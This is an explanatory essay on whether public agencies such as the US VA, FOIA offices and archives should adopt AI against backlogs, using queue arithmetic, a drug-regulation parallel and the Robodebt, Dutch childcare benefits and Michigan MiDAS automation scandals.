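# The costs of withholding AI from institutions overloaded with information

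## How backlogs form and where AI can enter the work

Many public bodies have to read documents to decide cases. A benefits agency reads medical files before it pays a disability pension. An archive reads old secret papers before it opens them to the public, and a US agency that gets a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request reads the records before it sends them out. When more cases come in than staff can read, people wait, sometimes for years, and the cases that have waited longer than a set limit make up the backlog. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do part of the reading. Using it risks wrong decisions made quickly and in bulk, but without it people may not get money or documents they have a right to. People disagree about which does more harm, and the answer depends a good deal on what the paperwork involves.

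Much of the evidence comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which paid over $195 billion in disability compensation to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025. These figures come from *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony by the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

### One claim, from filing to appeal

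John Cordle, a former Navy nuclear officer, filed a disability claim in 2022 for sleep apnea and restless leg syndrome, which he attributed to years of punishing watch schedules at sea. VA denied the claim three times. The Board of Veterans' Appeals approved it in late 2025, according to The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military. Cordle's disability rating, the percentage that sets the monthly payment, rose from 40% to 80%, which added $1,400 a month. The Board took only a month or two, so nearly all of the roughly three-year wait came before the case reached it.

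Filing and opening a claim are the quick parts. According to VA's instructions, a veteran can file online, by post, by fax or in person without attaching any evidence, and has up to a year to send it. Gatti (2024), who then ran VA's benefits automation, reported in the presentation *VBA Automation Helps Serve Veterans More Efficiently & Equitably* that more than 70% of claims were set up within 24 hours of the mail arriving.

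Staff then gather evidence. They request records from private doctors, search VA's own files, ask the veteran for more and often order a medical exam. VA tells claimants that this is usually the longest step, and a claim returns to it if the veteran sends something new during the later review or the reviewer finds a gap. After that, a rater weighs the evidence and sets the rating, and VA sends a letter. A veteran who disagrees can file a supplemental claim, ask for a higher-level review (a second look inside VA) or appeal to the Board.

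Cordle also filed in a bad year. The PACT Act, a 2022 law on toxic exposures, had just made millions more veterans eligible, and the pandemic had delayed medical exams.

### Queue arithmetic

A queue grows when arrivals exceed completions. Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs (DVA) received 109,221 claims in the year to June 2026 and finalised 94,433, a gap of nearly 15,000, according to its *Claims processing data* (2026). Claims often rise because the law changes. In 2010 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began to presume that certain diseases came from Agent Orange, the wartime herbicide, and Thomas counts 260,000 new and previously denied claims that it then had to decide.

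The average wait follows from two numbers:

average wait in days = cases pending ÷ cases completed per day

By Little's law, the average wait in a roughly steady queue equals the number of pending items divided by the number completed per day. In July 2026, VA's backlog of claims pending longer than 125 days stood just under 70,000, or 11.6% of all pending claims, according to Air Force Times' *VA claims backlog drops below 70,000 for first time in six years* (2026). That implies about 600,000 pending claims. VA processed 3 million claims in fiscal year 2025, or roughly 8,200 a day, so the formula gives an average wait of 73 days. VA reported an average of 77 days, according to U.S. Medicine.

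A small gap in that direction is expected, because VA's queue was shrinking and the claims it had just finished had joined when the queue was longer. Newer figures show a similar gap. *Are Veterans Better or Worse Off After 2 Years of Trump?* (Higham, 2026) gives 3.11 million claims for fiscal year 2026, and with that number the formula yields 70 days, compared with a reported 75.6 in September. For the Australian queue, with about 103,000 claims outstanding, the formula yields near 400 days, but this is only a rough guide because that queue is still growing.

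The formula also provides a check on claims about any tool. Saving a reader twenty minutes shortens the average wait only if it leads to more completed cases.

An average doesn't show how long the slowest claims take, and the 125-day limit doesn't show why claims are slow. In *Faster Decisions, Stronger Outcomes*, a statement to Congress for the Veterans of Foreign Wars (VFW), Gallucci calls the limit arbitrary because it lumps together claims that are slow for unrelated reasons. Claims about military sexual trauma were slow because they needed specialised staff, while a group of gastrointestinal claims was slow because VA had changed its regulations and had to redo work. Gallucci would prefer to treat each stage as its own backlog.

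The same arithmetic applies to each stage. In July 2026 about 80% of pending claims were in evidence gathering, so that stage accounted for about 80% of the average wait, or 58 days out of 73. Paul Shute, who used to direct VA's benefits automation, gave The War Horse a similar estimate from experience. He said about 86% of a claim's pending time went on gathering the evidence, making sense of it and then getting a decision to the veteran. That could include some of the time spent deciding, but the decision itself is one of the quickest parts.

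AI could remove at most 80% or 86% of the wait, and probably much less, because part of that time is spent waiting for a hospital to send a file or for a doctor to hold an exam, and software that reads faster shortens neither. AI can help where VA asks for things it already has. VFW representatives say this happens "far too often", according to Gallucci. But AI can also add delay. AFGE, the union that represents VA staff, complains in its *Statement for the Record* (2026) that automated screening of private medical records takes 15 to 30 days before a human processor may see them, and that the screening then misreads some of what veterans are claiming. The union has jobs to protect, but the delay it describes is specific enough for VA to confirm or deny.

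Mistakes also add to the backlog, because wrongly decided cases come back. A VA official told Congress that about 11% of decisions lead to an appeal. At 3 million decisions a year, that would be about 330,000 more cases, most of which go into queues that the 77-day average excludes.

### Three jobs and three kinds of tool

The reading breaks down into finding, summarising and deciding. Finding means locating the pages that bear on a case. In *PACT Act Implementation*, another VFW statement, Orto describes how this still takes a lot of manual searching at VA, across systems that do not connect. Summarising means turning those pages into something a decision-maker can use. Deciding means granting or refusing the claim, or releasing or withholding the record.

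The word "AI" is used for tools that work in different ways. Rules-based automation applies rules that people wrote and does not learn from data. A trained classifier learns from past human decisions how to sort new cases into categories, and the US State Department uses one to sort old diplomatic cables. A language model, trained on large amounts of text, can search, summarise and draft.

Much of what people call AI in this debate is rules-based. VA pays a monthly benefit to survivors of veterans whose deaths resulted from their service, and since 2020 software has granted some claims for it. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) describes the process. The system scans the application and the death certificate, extracts the data and decides the claim using predefined rules, not machine learning. If the claim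 meets every rule, the system can grant it, authorise the payment and produce the letter without staff involvement. Claims it cannot grant go to staff.

Neither law nor common usage clearly separates AI from other automation. Harris (2025), in GAO testimony, noted that scientists and industry have no agreed definition of AI, and quoted a federal statute that covers any machine-based system making "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that humans define. A rules engine that grants a pension fits that definition. A disability lawyer described VA's systems more casually to WFDD (2026), a North Carolina radio station: "some of them are AI, some of them are not".

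Rule-based systems and language models fail in different ways. A faulty rule makes the same mistake every time until someone rewrites it, which harms the people affected but makes the fault fairly easy to trace. A language model may get one file right and the next wrong, and Thomas warns that even its designers may be unable to explain why. Poor audit results for the survivors' system are therefore evidence against automating without checks, but only weak evidence about how well a language model would summarise a medical file.

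VA's main tool for disability claims, Automated Decision Support, mixes the kinds. Gatti walks through it:

1. Software reads the incoming mail, typed or handwritten, and classifies the conditions claimed. VA trained this part to cope with the many ways people describe an illness.
2. It checks whether the claim suits automation. It passes to staff any claim for a condition that VA has already denied, any file without service treatment records, and conditions that go to specialists.
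3. It pulls records from VA hospitals and the veteran's file and lists the relevant findings in a summary document. In VA's tests, retrieving scanned images this way saved 70 minutes a claim on average.
4. A rules engine compares the findings with the legal criteria for the condition. If there is enough to go on, it marks the claim ready for a human rater. Otherwise it orders an exam.

The check in step 2 would have sent Cordle's claim to staff after the first denial. The tool sensibly takes the more straightforward cases, so it can shorten the longest waits only indirectly, by freeing staff time.

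VA describes all this as decision support, meaning that a person still decides. The Veterans Benefits Administration's *Automated Decision Support & Veteran Service Officers FAQ* (2022) assured veterans' representatives that it "is not end-to-end automation" and that processors keep full discretion. That is accurate for the rating, but less clearly so for step 4. The Veterans Benefits Administration's *Automated Decision Support (ADS) Quick Reference Guide* (2022) has the rules engine determine whether the medical evidence is sufficient, and a veteran whose file falls short gets an exam and a longer wait. Someone who reads only the summary may also miss evidence that the search missed, which is presumably why the same guide tells processors to review all the pertinent evidence themselves.

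AI may take on more of the work. In its AI strategy, VA (2025) expected AI to handle document intake, classification and "preliminary adjudication", which sounds like a first draft of the decision. Claimants are using AI too. An 80-year-old Marine veteran told The War Horse about using ChatGPT to write the narrative for a supplemental claim, and got a 100% rating six weeks later. If many others do the same, VA could receive more claims as well as complete more.

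### How an agency ends up without a tool

Withholding AI here means leaving an available AI tool out of a task, even if no one has banned it or decided against using it.

Law can limit how much of the work is automated. The PACT Act required VA to plan for automated decision support, but on the principle that automation "should not be end-to-end" and that claims processors would still make the decisions to grant. A principle in a planning requirement is a weak constraint, though. The VA Office of Inspector General found that the system for survivors' claims was granting them end to end anyway, and that VA's plan had not fully explained this to Congress.

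An agency can also stop its own project. VA had listed a tool called Smart Ratings Recommendation, which would have proposed a rating for a human to approve, but then told The War Horse that it had paused the work indefinitely. The War Horse did not report a reason, so it is hard to know whether the pause was due to caution, cost or a failed test.

More often, the cause is a set of practical obstacles. VA officials told GAO that generative AI (the family that includes language models) has to comply with many rules on cybersecurity, privacy and procurement, and that privacy policy can stop them from sharing information with other agencies. They also reported trouble finding the computing power and the money. Thomas adds a severe shortage of federal staff who know the technology. None of these people set out to keep veterans waiting, and some of the rules protect veterans' medical records,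 but the obstacles still keep the tool from reaching the VA.

Finally, an AI company can refuse to supply an agency, either because its own policy rules out the use or because it will not sell on the agency's terms.

### Two ways to be wrong, and the human baseline

A benefits office can wrongly pay someone who is not entitled or wrongly refuse someone who is. In the survivors' system, the inspector general found grants with no medical evidence tying the death to military service. *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) describes a flawed denial. Paul Rushing, an Army veteran, had a stroke at 54 that he blames on toxic chemicals at a base in Louisiana. VA's denial letter relied on a medical finding that his doctor had never made and discussed conditions unrelated to his case. Rushing suspects someone copied and pasted from another veteran's letter,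 an error that can happen without AI. The letter does not establish whether he is entitled to the money.

Officials reviewing government records can make two kinds of error. They can release something that should have stayed protected, such as an informant's name, or withhold something that could be public. Both errors can happen in answering FOIA requests and in declassification, the review that removes secrecy from government records. In the United States, this review is due after 25 years for most permanent records.

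Some of these errors are noticed more often than others. Veterans have a reason to appeal when VA wrongly denies their claims, but not when it wrongly pays them. With records, wrongful releases are noticed more often than wrongful refusals, because a reader who is denied a harmless document can't see that it was harmless. An error count based on complaints will therefore overrepresent wrongful denials of claims and wrongful releases of records.

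The fair comparison for any tool is the human baseline, meaning the speed and error rate of the process already in place. For VA's disability claims, The War Horse reported a three-month accuracy of about 94% for individual medical issues, against a target of 98%, and 84% for whole claims. Roughly one claim in six therefore contains a mistake under the current process. The two accuracy figures are consistent with each other, because if each issue has a 94% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a claim with three issues will be entirely right about 83% of the time.

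The accuracy baseline also has weaknesses. VA's quality specialists calculate it by checking three to five random claims per rater each month, which Derek Debus, a lawyer who represents veterans, compared to police officers investigating themselves. He would instead count how many appeals succeed or are sent back for another review. The published percentages also do not separate wrongful grants from wrongful denials. Many raters already work from the software's summaries, so a new tool that gets 94% of issues right would be matching people who have had software help. The figures do not measure how accurate the same people would be without that help.

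## The case for using AI now: waiting is also a harm

If about one VA claim in six already contains a mistake, keeping software out of the work does not protect claimants from error. At its strongest, the case for adopting AI quickly has four steps:

1. Waiting harms people. A veteran goes without a pension, or a journalist without a document, for as long as the case sits.
2. Tools that agencies could use today would shorten the wait.
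3. The existing process makes errors too, so only a tool's errors beyond the human baseline count against it.
4. An official who keeps the tool out is therefore choosing an outcome that has victims, and owes as good a justification as an official who brings it in.

The conclusion is about the burden of proof, so an agency may still refuse a bad tool as long as somebody has compared the harm of using it with the harm of doing without it. Step 4 also assumes that failing to help people is about as bad as harming them, which many moral philosophers reject.

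The first three steps imply a comparison. A tool does less harm than the present process if:

days saved per case × harm of a day's wait > extra errors per case × harm of an error

Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool takes 20 days off every case and adds one wrongful denial per hundred cases. It then saves 2,000 days of waiting for each extra denial. Cordle's claim took roughly three years, or about 1,100 days, to put right, so if the extra denials are like that one, the tool reduces total waiting. With two extra denials per hundred cases, it slightly increases total waiting. The result is worse if some of the people wrongly refused never appeal, because their wait doesn't end. The calculation also treats 20 days each for a hundred people as equal to 2,000 days for one person, which not everyone will accept.

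### Unread email and old cables

Jason Baron, the first director of litigation at the US National Archives, applied this reasoning to FOIA in *The Case For Applying AI to FOIA Processing* (2023). Large agencies hold tens to hundreds of millions of emails, and FOIA staff mostly search them by keyword. These searches miss many relevant emails and return many irrelevant ones, which someone has to read. Staff must then check what they find for personal details and other material that the law lets them withhold. Without AI, Baron wrote, FOIA offices in large agencies will "simply be overwhelmed".

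*FOIA's Future* (Baron and Wilczek, 2026) reports that the federal FOIA backlog rose from 71,790 requests in 2012 to 222,328 in 2024. In one lawsuit, the Food and Drug Administration argued that it needed until 2074 to process a single request. The National Archives holds 634 million White House emails and has opened less than 1% of them to the public, largely because archivists screen them by hand for personal information. At one email a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, one archivist would need about 5,300 years to check them all.

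Lawyers in large private lawsuits already use technology-assisted review (TAR), in which a trained classifier finds the relevant documents. Baron and Wilczek quote a federal judge who wrote in 2016 that "it might be unreasonable for a party to decline to use TAR" one day, but not yet. The judge's point is an example of step 4. In a 2024 self-assessment, 18.6% of federal agencies reported using some form of AI for FOIA. Baron and Wilczek found that most of this was keyword searching, removing duplicates and blacking out things like social security numbers. They call the business case for going further "overwhelmingly clear", but accept that software finds it harder to spot exempt material that has no fixed format.

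Timothy Kootz, a deputy assistant secretary at the US State Department, told a panel in May 2026 that the department expects its work on declassifying cables to grow five-fold in the coming years, and that "without AI, we simply can't keep up", according to Federal News Network's *Agencies look to AI, automation amid growth in digital records*. If reviewers are only just keeping pace today, and neither their number nor their speed changes, a five-fold increase would make the backlog grow each year by four times the number of cables they now review in a year.

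The forecast is fairly believable, since the number of cables due for review depends on how many the department sent decades earlier. Kootz's other claim, that AI tools already review cables "faster and more consistently than a human team", needs more support. A tool can be consistent and still be wrong, for example by withholding the same harmless cable every time. Kootz was also describing the department's own programme, on a panel sponsored by Casepoint, which sells records software.

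### Underuse as a cost

*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) supplied terms for this argument by distinguishing good use of AI from overuse, misuse and underuse. Overuse and misuse create risks, while underuse creates an opportunity cost, the loss of whatever good the technology would have done. The paper's expert committee blamed underuse on clumsy regulation, too little investment and public backlash like that against genetically modified crops, and worried that societies would underuse AI "out of fear of overuse or misuse". Concern about underuse has since become fairly mainstream. The OECD (2025) warned governments that not adopting AI also carries risks, including a widening gap between what public bodies and private firms can do.

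Floridi and colleagues, however, define "use" as good use and "underuse" as falling short of it for the wrong reasons. Calling a tool underused therefore assumes that it would have done good and that the reasons for leaving it out were poor. VA's pause of its rating tool may have been underuse or sensible caution, and calling it underuse doesn't settle which.

The case for using AI now would be stronger if we could measure what is lost by waiting. In *The underuse of AI in the health sector*, Pagallo, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023) define the opportunity cost of underusing AI as the gain in productivity and quality that a health system would get from using it sufficiently, minus the price of buying and maintaining it. They see some of the easiest gains in paperwork such as claims processing. But they say that research on these costs "is in its infancy", so the cost has been defined much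 better than it has been measured.

Supporters of adoption have their own reasons to want safeguards, since a careless launch can lead to AI being withheld for years. *From What to How*, a 2019 review of AI ethics tools, warns that a single scandal could stifle innovation and that lost public acceptance could reduce adoption. Floridi and colleagues recommended safeguards including a European oversight agency for AI, monitoring of systems after release, and a way for injured people to get redress.

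### Why delay is harder to see than error

Harm from delay is harder to trace than harm from a wrong decision, which has a date, a file and someone responsible for it. Paul Rushing, the veteran who had a stroke, can point to a false sentence in VA's denial letter, but a veteran whose claim has spent five months in evidence gathering has no such sentence, because on most of those days nobody decided anything.

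Agencies publish backlog figures, so the total delay is visible, but its cause is much harder to see. No file records that a claim would have closed in March if the agency had bought a better search tool, because establishing that requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Pagallo and colleagues list this invisibility among the possible reasons researchers have measured so little of the harm from waiting.

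FOIA is a partial exception. The law generally gives an agency 20 working days to respond, so it is clear when a response is late, and the requester can sue. Few requesters can afford to sue, and even a lawsuit may not show whether better software would have prevented the delay.

People can describe the harms of not using AI if asked. *Particip-AI* (2024), a framework for surveying the public about future uses of AI, includes categories for these harms, such as human error, physical injury and less transparency. An appeals system collects complaints about decisions, so it receives none about a tool that an agency never bought.

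### The drug-approval parallel

Drug regulation is a well-studied example of the same imbalance. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and removed a 180-day limit on the FDA's review. The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the US market under the old law.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated the cost of the change. The paper's model explained the number of new drugs before 1962 from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after the change, but the average from 1963 to 1970 was 16. Peltzman valued the benefits patients lost at $300 million to $400 million a year, much more than they saved by not buying ineffective drugs. Including higher prices from weaker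 competition, the estimated net cost was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases. Peltzman dealt with safety in a separate study.

James Jondrow had earlier reached the opposite conclusion, that benefits were well above costs. Grabowski compared the two analyses in *Drug Regulation and Innovation* and found that the main difference was that Peltzman counted the effective drugs that never reached patients and Jondrow did not.

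Peltzman's estimate had critics. The FDA's commissioner at the time, Alexander Schmidt, argued that medical research had reached a plateau, and showed that new drugs had become rarer in other countries too. A plateau probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because the number of new drugs introduced in the United States also fell relative to Britain's, from 1.13 times as many in 1960–61 to 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Other economists objected to the way Peltzman inferred patients' losses from shifts in total demand. Grabowski thought Peltzman's conclusion would hold under a different method of valuation if the law had caused most of the decline.

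Grabowski also explained why a regulator might accept such losses. An agency faces a heavy penalty if it approves a drug that turns out to be dangerous, while the harm from delay is less visible and falls on other people. *FDA's Dr. No's*, an attack on the FDA from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls wrongful delay "usually a media non-event".

Delay usually escapes blame, but not always. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* put the average approval time at 20 months and criticised the delay in getting important drugs to patients. In the 1980s AIDS activists stormed the FDA's headquarters. They knew what they were waiting for and who was holding it up, which is rarely true of people in a claims backlog. Reviewers have also complained of pressure to approve drugs. According to an oral history from the FDA, several of them told a 1974 hearing that they had been pressed to approve drugs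 they considered unproven or even unsafe.

### Where drugs and office software differ

Companies test drugs in trials before the FDA approves them for sale, but most office software goes into use without a comparable process. Some AI is reviewed before use. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on approving advanced AI systems, cites more than 800 AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA had approved by May 2024. A program that summarises pension files needs no such approval.

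This difference weakens the parallel, because a complaint that a regulator delayed a good drug depends on some evidence that the drug was good. That evidence may not exist for an office tool. VA's 70-minute saving on retrieval measures the speed of one task, not how many veterans VA would wrongly refuse because of the tool.

In another respect, the difference supports adoption. Time spent on drug trials produces knowledge, but an agency that doesn't use a tool learns nothing about it unless somebody is testing it.

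Peltzman's result also depended on patients and doctors having a choice. Sixteen drugs that experts rated ineffective or poor value lost an average of about 13% of their market share a year, so the waste on them shrank as buyers learned. Veterans have no other agency to take their VA claims to. A bad tool in a public agency may therefore stay in use until an auditor catches it. VA's software had been granting some survivors' claims since 2020, but the inspector general's review didn't appear until 2026.

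For new drugs, Grabowski suggested a compromise called gradual monitored release. Selected doctors and hospitals would get a drug early and in return closely track its benefits and side effects before the FDA allowed general use. An agency could do the same with an AI tool by starting with one type of claim. Some people would get decisions sooner while the agency gathered the evidence it lacked.

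### Whether the tools shorten the wait

Step 2 of the argument needs the most evidence. If a tool doesn't shorten the wait, nothing offsets any errors it adds, however badly people suffer while they wait. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* reports that AI makes individual workers more productive but that evidence of gains for their organisations is weak. Most governments also lack the processes to measure AI's benefits as a whole, according to Global Government Forum's *OECD urges governments to take 'high-benefit, low-risk' approach to AI* (2025).

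Baron and Kootz mostly offer evidence about how fast a machine does a task. Baron and Wilczek write that litigation searches that used to take many months now take a fraction of the time. After a FOIA search, though, people still have to decide what to withhold, and a search that misses fewer records may give them more to read. Kootz's claim covers the review itself, which is closer to the whole job, but Kootz gives no waiting time. Step 2 needs a comparison of how long people waited with the tool and how long similar people waited without it.

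## The case for holding back until a system is shown to be safe

People who would hold AI back agree that there is little evidence on whether these tools shorten the wait. They conclude that whoever wants to install one should produce the evidence first.

Their argument starts from the risk that software will make the same mistake in every case. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff decide 100,000 claims a year and get 5% of them wrong. Their mistakes are mostly unrelated, so the total stays close to 5,000 every year. If an agency replaces them with a single rule that has a 5% chance of being wrong about everybody, the expected number of mistakes is still 5,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 100,000. The two arrangements look equal when compared by average errors per case, but an appeals office that can handle 5,000 mistakes would be overwhelmed by 100,000.

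Many benefit claimants are also badly placed to fight a wrong decision because they have little money or are ill. Officials tend to defer to a computer's answer, which psychologists call automation bias, and a mistake may go unnoticed if nobody can see how the system reached that answer. Once an agency has counted on the savings, it has reasons not to look for mistakes. An agency that waits can still adopt the tool next year, but the delay isn't fully reversible, because people who spend that year in a queue can't recover the time.

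Whoever deploys the system therefore has to prove that it is safe, whereas the case for adopting AI quickly puts the burden of proof on those who want to wait. Much of the evidence comes from three government programmes.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the commission's overview. The scheme worked like this:

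1. Software compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with what the person had declared to the welfare department.
2. If the figures differed, the department told the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year.
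4. Wherever the average was too high for the benefit paid that fortnight, the software recorded an overpayment. The department then demanded the money, often with a 10% penalty, and could send debt collectors or take the person's tax refund.

The law, however, based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over the whole year as A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software finds undeclared income in 13 fortnights when the person earned nothing. Errors like this don't cancel out, because people claim benefits when they are earning less than usual, and a yearly average tends to overstate their income in those fortnights.

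Under the earlier system, officers had checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. In its pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online process, had debts based on averaging. The department had deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off the letters. It also asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

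Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. Tribunal members later cancelled individual debts for that reason, but the department corrected those cases and otherwise ignored the rulings. A law firm's draft advice reached the same conclusion in August 2018, and nobody acted on it. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, more than three years after the full launch. A faulty fixed rule may be easy to trace, but someone still has to be willing to fix it, and the government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

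The Australian government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. *Robodebt*, a page by the Australian Greens, a political party, cites the royal commission for a net cost of A$565 million. The government paid about A$112 million more in 2022 to settle a class action, and evidence from the royal commission later led to a second settlement. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

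About 125,000 registered claimants will share the settlement, according to SBS, the Australian broadcaster. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set aside A$403.55 million for them after the litigation funder's commission and other deductions, an average of roughly A$3,200 each. It proposed fixed payments of A$350 to A$1,750, and up to A$50,000 for people who could show that a debt had contributed to an injury or psychiatric illness. Some relatives could also claim if a debt had contributed to a person's death. The lawyers running the settlement expect to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

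### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, using a model trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Staff checked the highest-scoring new applications by hand, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. For part of that time, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch, which the country's data protection authority later found discriminatory.

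A check could ruin a family because the recovery rules let the tax office reclaim a whole year's allowance, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, if parents could not prove that they had paid a small part of the childcare bill themselves. When officials suspected a childcare agency of fraud, they also stopped payments to the parents who used it, including those who had done nothing wrong. The classifier therefore flagged only some of the victims, and the recovery rules probably caused more of the harm than it did.

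Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the tax office, warned in 2017 that it had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them. The country's highest administrative court continued to support reclaiming the full amount until October 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and Palmen later became the minister responsible for redress.

About 69,500 parents had applied for redress by the end of 2023, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site. Written answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, put the average payment to a recognised victim at about €40,400 after a full assessment. About 60% received the €30,000 minimum. The government had paid just over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised victims. It has also cancelled about €1 billion of victims' debts to public bodies.

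That redress, which people assessed case by case, has also had problems. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that officials had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If so, nearly half the recognised victims should not have qualified, and the mistake cost at least €600 million. NRC's sources said that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and that the mistake had delayed help for the real victims.

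Many of them are still waiting for additional damages. According to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026), a foundation that handles these claims was completing about 300 a month in September 2026. Palmen said then that it needed to complete at least 675 a month to meet the end-of-2027 target. That suggests around 10,000 outstanding cases, which would take until mid-2029 at 300 a month. The total budget is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

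The cost to the state could grow. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, three members of parliament, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), asked the government about the ruling.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which used fixed rules and could find people guilty of fraud without staff involvement. When an employer's records did not match a claim, the software could spread a quarter's wages evenly across its weeks, much as Robodebt did with fortnights. It then sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If they did not answer within ten days, the system could automatically find them guilty of fraud. The penalty was up to four times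 the alleged overpayment, plus interest, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in August 2015, after about 22 months. Two years later it finished reviewing its decisions from that period. The review showed that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the computer had made alone were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were also wrong, for a total of about 44,000 false findings.

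The 44% figure matters to anyone who expects human reviewers to catch a machine's mistakes, because staff approved thousands of false accusations. They may have deferred to the computer, had too many cases to review, or had nothing to check beyond the information the computer had already used. The gap between the two figures does not measure how much the reviewers helped, since the cases that reached them may have been different from the others.

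Michigan refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the state's supreme court ruled that victims could sue for damages over violations of their constitutional rights. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, nine years after the system launched.

### Accusing people and reading their files

All three programmes looked for fraud or money to recover, and left claimants to prove that they had done nothing wrong. In Australia and Michigan, a person who never saw the first message could lose by default.

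Only the Dutch system used a learned model. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, noted that Robodebt "was not technically an AI system". The cases are therefore only weak evidence about language models, as is the audit of VA's survivors' system. Three scandals also cannot establish how often automation goes wrong, because public inquiries rarely examine software that works.

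These cases are stronger evidence for testing before launch. Australia already had the legal warning and the pilot results for Robodebt, so demanding proof that the scheme was lawful and accurate would have taken little extra work and could have stopped it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them.

Supporters of adoption reply that these cases show the dangers of automated accusation, which is a different job from finding a record or granting a pension. When VA's survivors' system can't grant a claim, the applicant waits for a person to handle it, as they would have without the system, whereas Robodebt turned unresolved cases into debts. A wrongful grant also does less immediate harm to the recipient, although they may suffer later if the agency asks for the money back.

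This reply works well for tools that can only grant claims, but it is less convincing for tools that read records, because a missed record can lead to a wrongful denial. VA staff have complained that the agency's claims tool makes this kind of mistake, according to *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026).

Those who favor caution answer that an agency can buy a tool for one purpose and use it for another. Before Robodebt, the welfare department had matched its records against tax data for years, but only to choose which files an officer should examine. Under Robodebt it treated the same data as proof of a debt. The Dutch classifier also had a use that sounds harmless, which was to sort applications so that staff knew which to check. Michigan bought MiDAS to run its whole unemployment insurance system, and fraud findings were only one part of that work.

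In each case, though, the harm depended on people choosing the harmful use or writing the rules that made it harmful. An agency could adopt a reading tool and require a new review before anyone uses its output against a claimant. The risk of repurposing is a good reason for that kind of restriction, but a weaker reason to leave the files unread.

### VA's screening of medical questionnaires

VA is now developing a fraud-screening tool that raises the same questions. VA helps set a veteran's disability rating using a Disability Benefits Questionnaire, in which a doctor, who can be private, describes the veteran's condition. In February 2026 James Smith, a VA benefits official, told Congress that the tool, built with Microsoft's Power BI data analysis software, would be able to analyse just over a million questionnaires dating back to 2010. According to Task & Purpose's *VA responds to worries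 about new focus on ‘telltale signs’ of fraud*, the warning signs include missing information beside the signature and a doctor's address more than 100 miles from the veteran's home.

The distance test could easily flag honest veterans. Andrew Tangen, who heads an association of county officials who help veterans file claims, supports automated screening but points out that many veterans see mental health providers by video. A veteran in Minnesota might reasonably use one in Texas. Ryan Gurganious, a Marine veteran and former Social Security claims worker, wrote in *The VA and Artificial Intelligence* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that VA itself has sent veterans to clinics in neighbouring states for exams.

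VA bases the project on a 2024 review by its inspector general. Of nearly 32,000 claims completed in 2022, 69% (about 22,000) had at least one indicator of potential fraud risk, with an estimated value of $390 million, according to Air Force Times' *VA’s review of disability claims for fraud won’t include past filings* (2026). Unless most of the claims were fraudulent, which nobody has shown, many of the flagged ones must have been honest. A tool that flagged claims on any single indicator would give investigators far too many names.

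VA says critics have misunderstood the project. Its press secretary, Peter Kasperowicz, said the tool relies on manual data entry and is "not an AI tool". He said it is meant to catch companies that pose as medical providers or overcharge veterans. VA will study old questionnaires for patterns but will not reopen those claims, and it promises that nobody will lose benefits "because of this effort". In June 2026 it said it was not yet using the tool.

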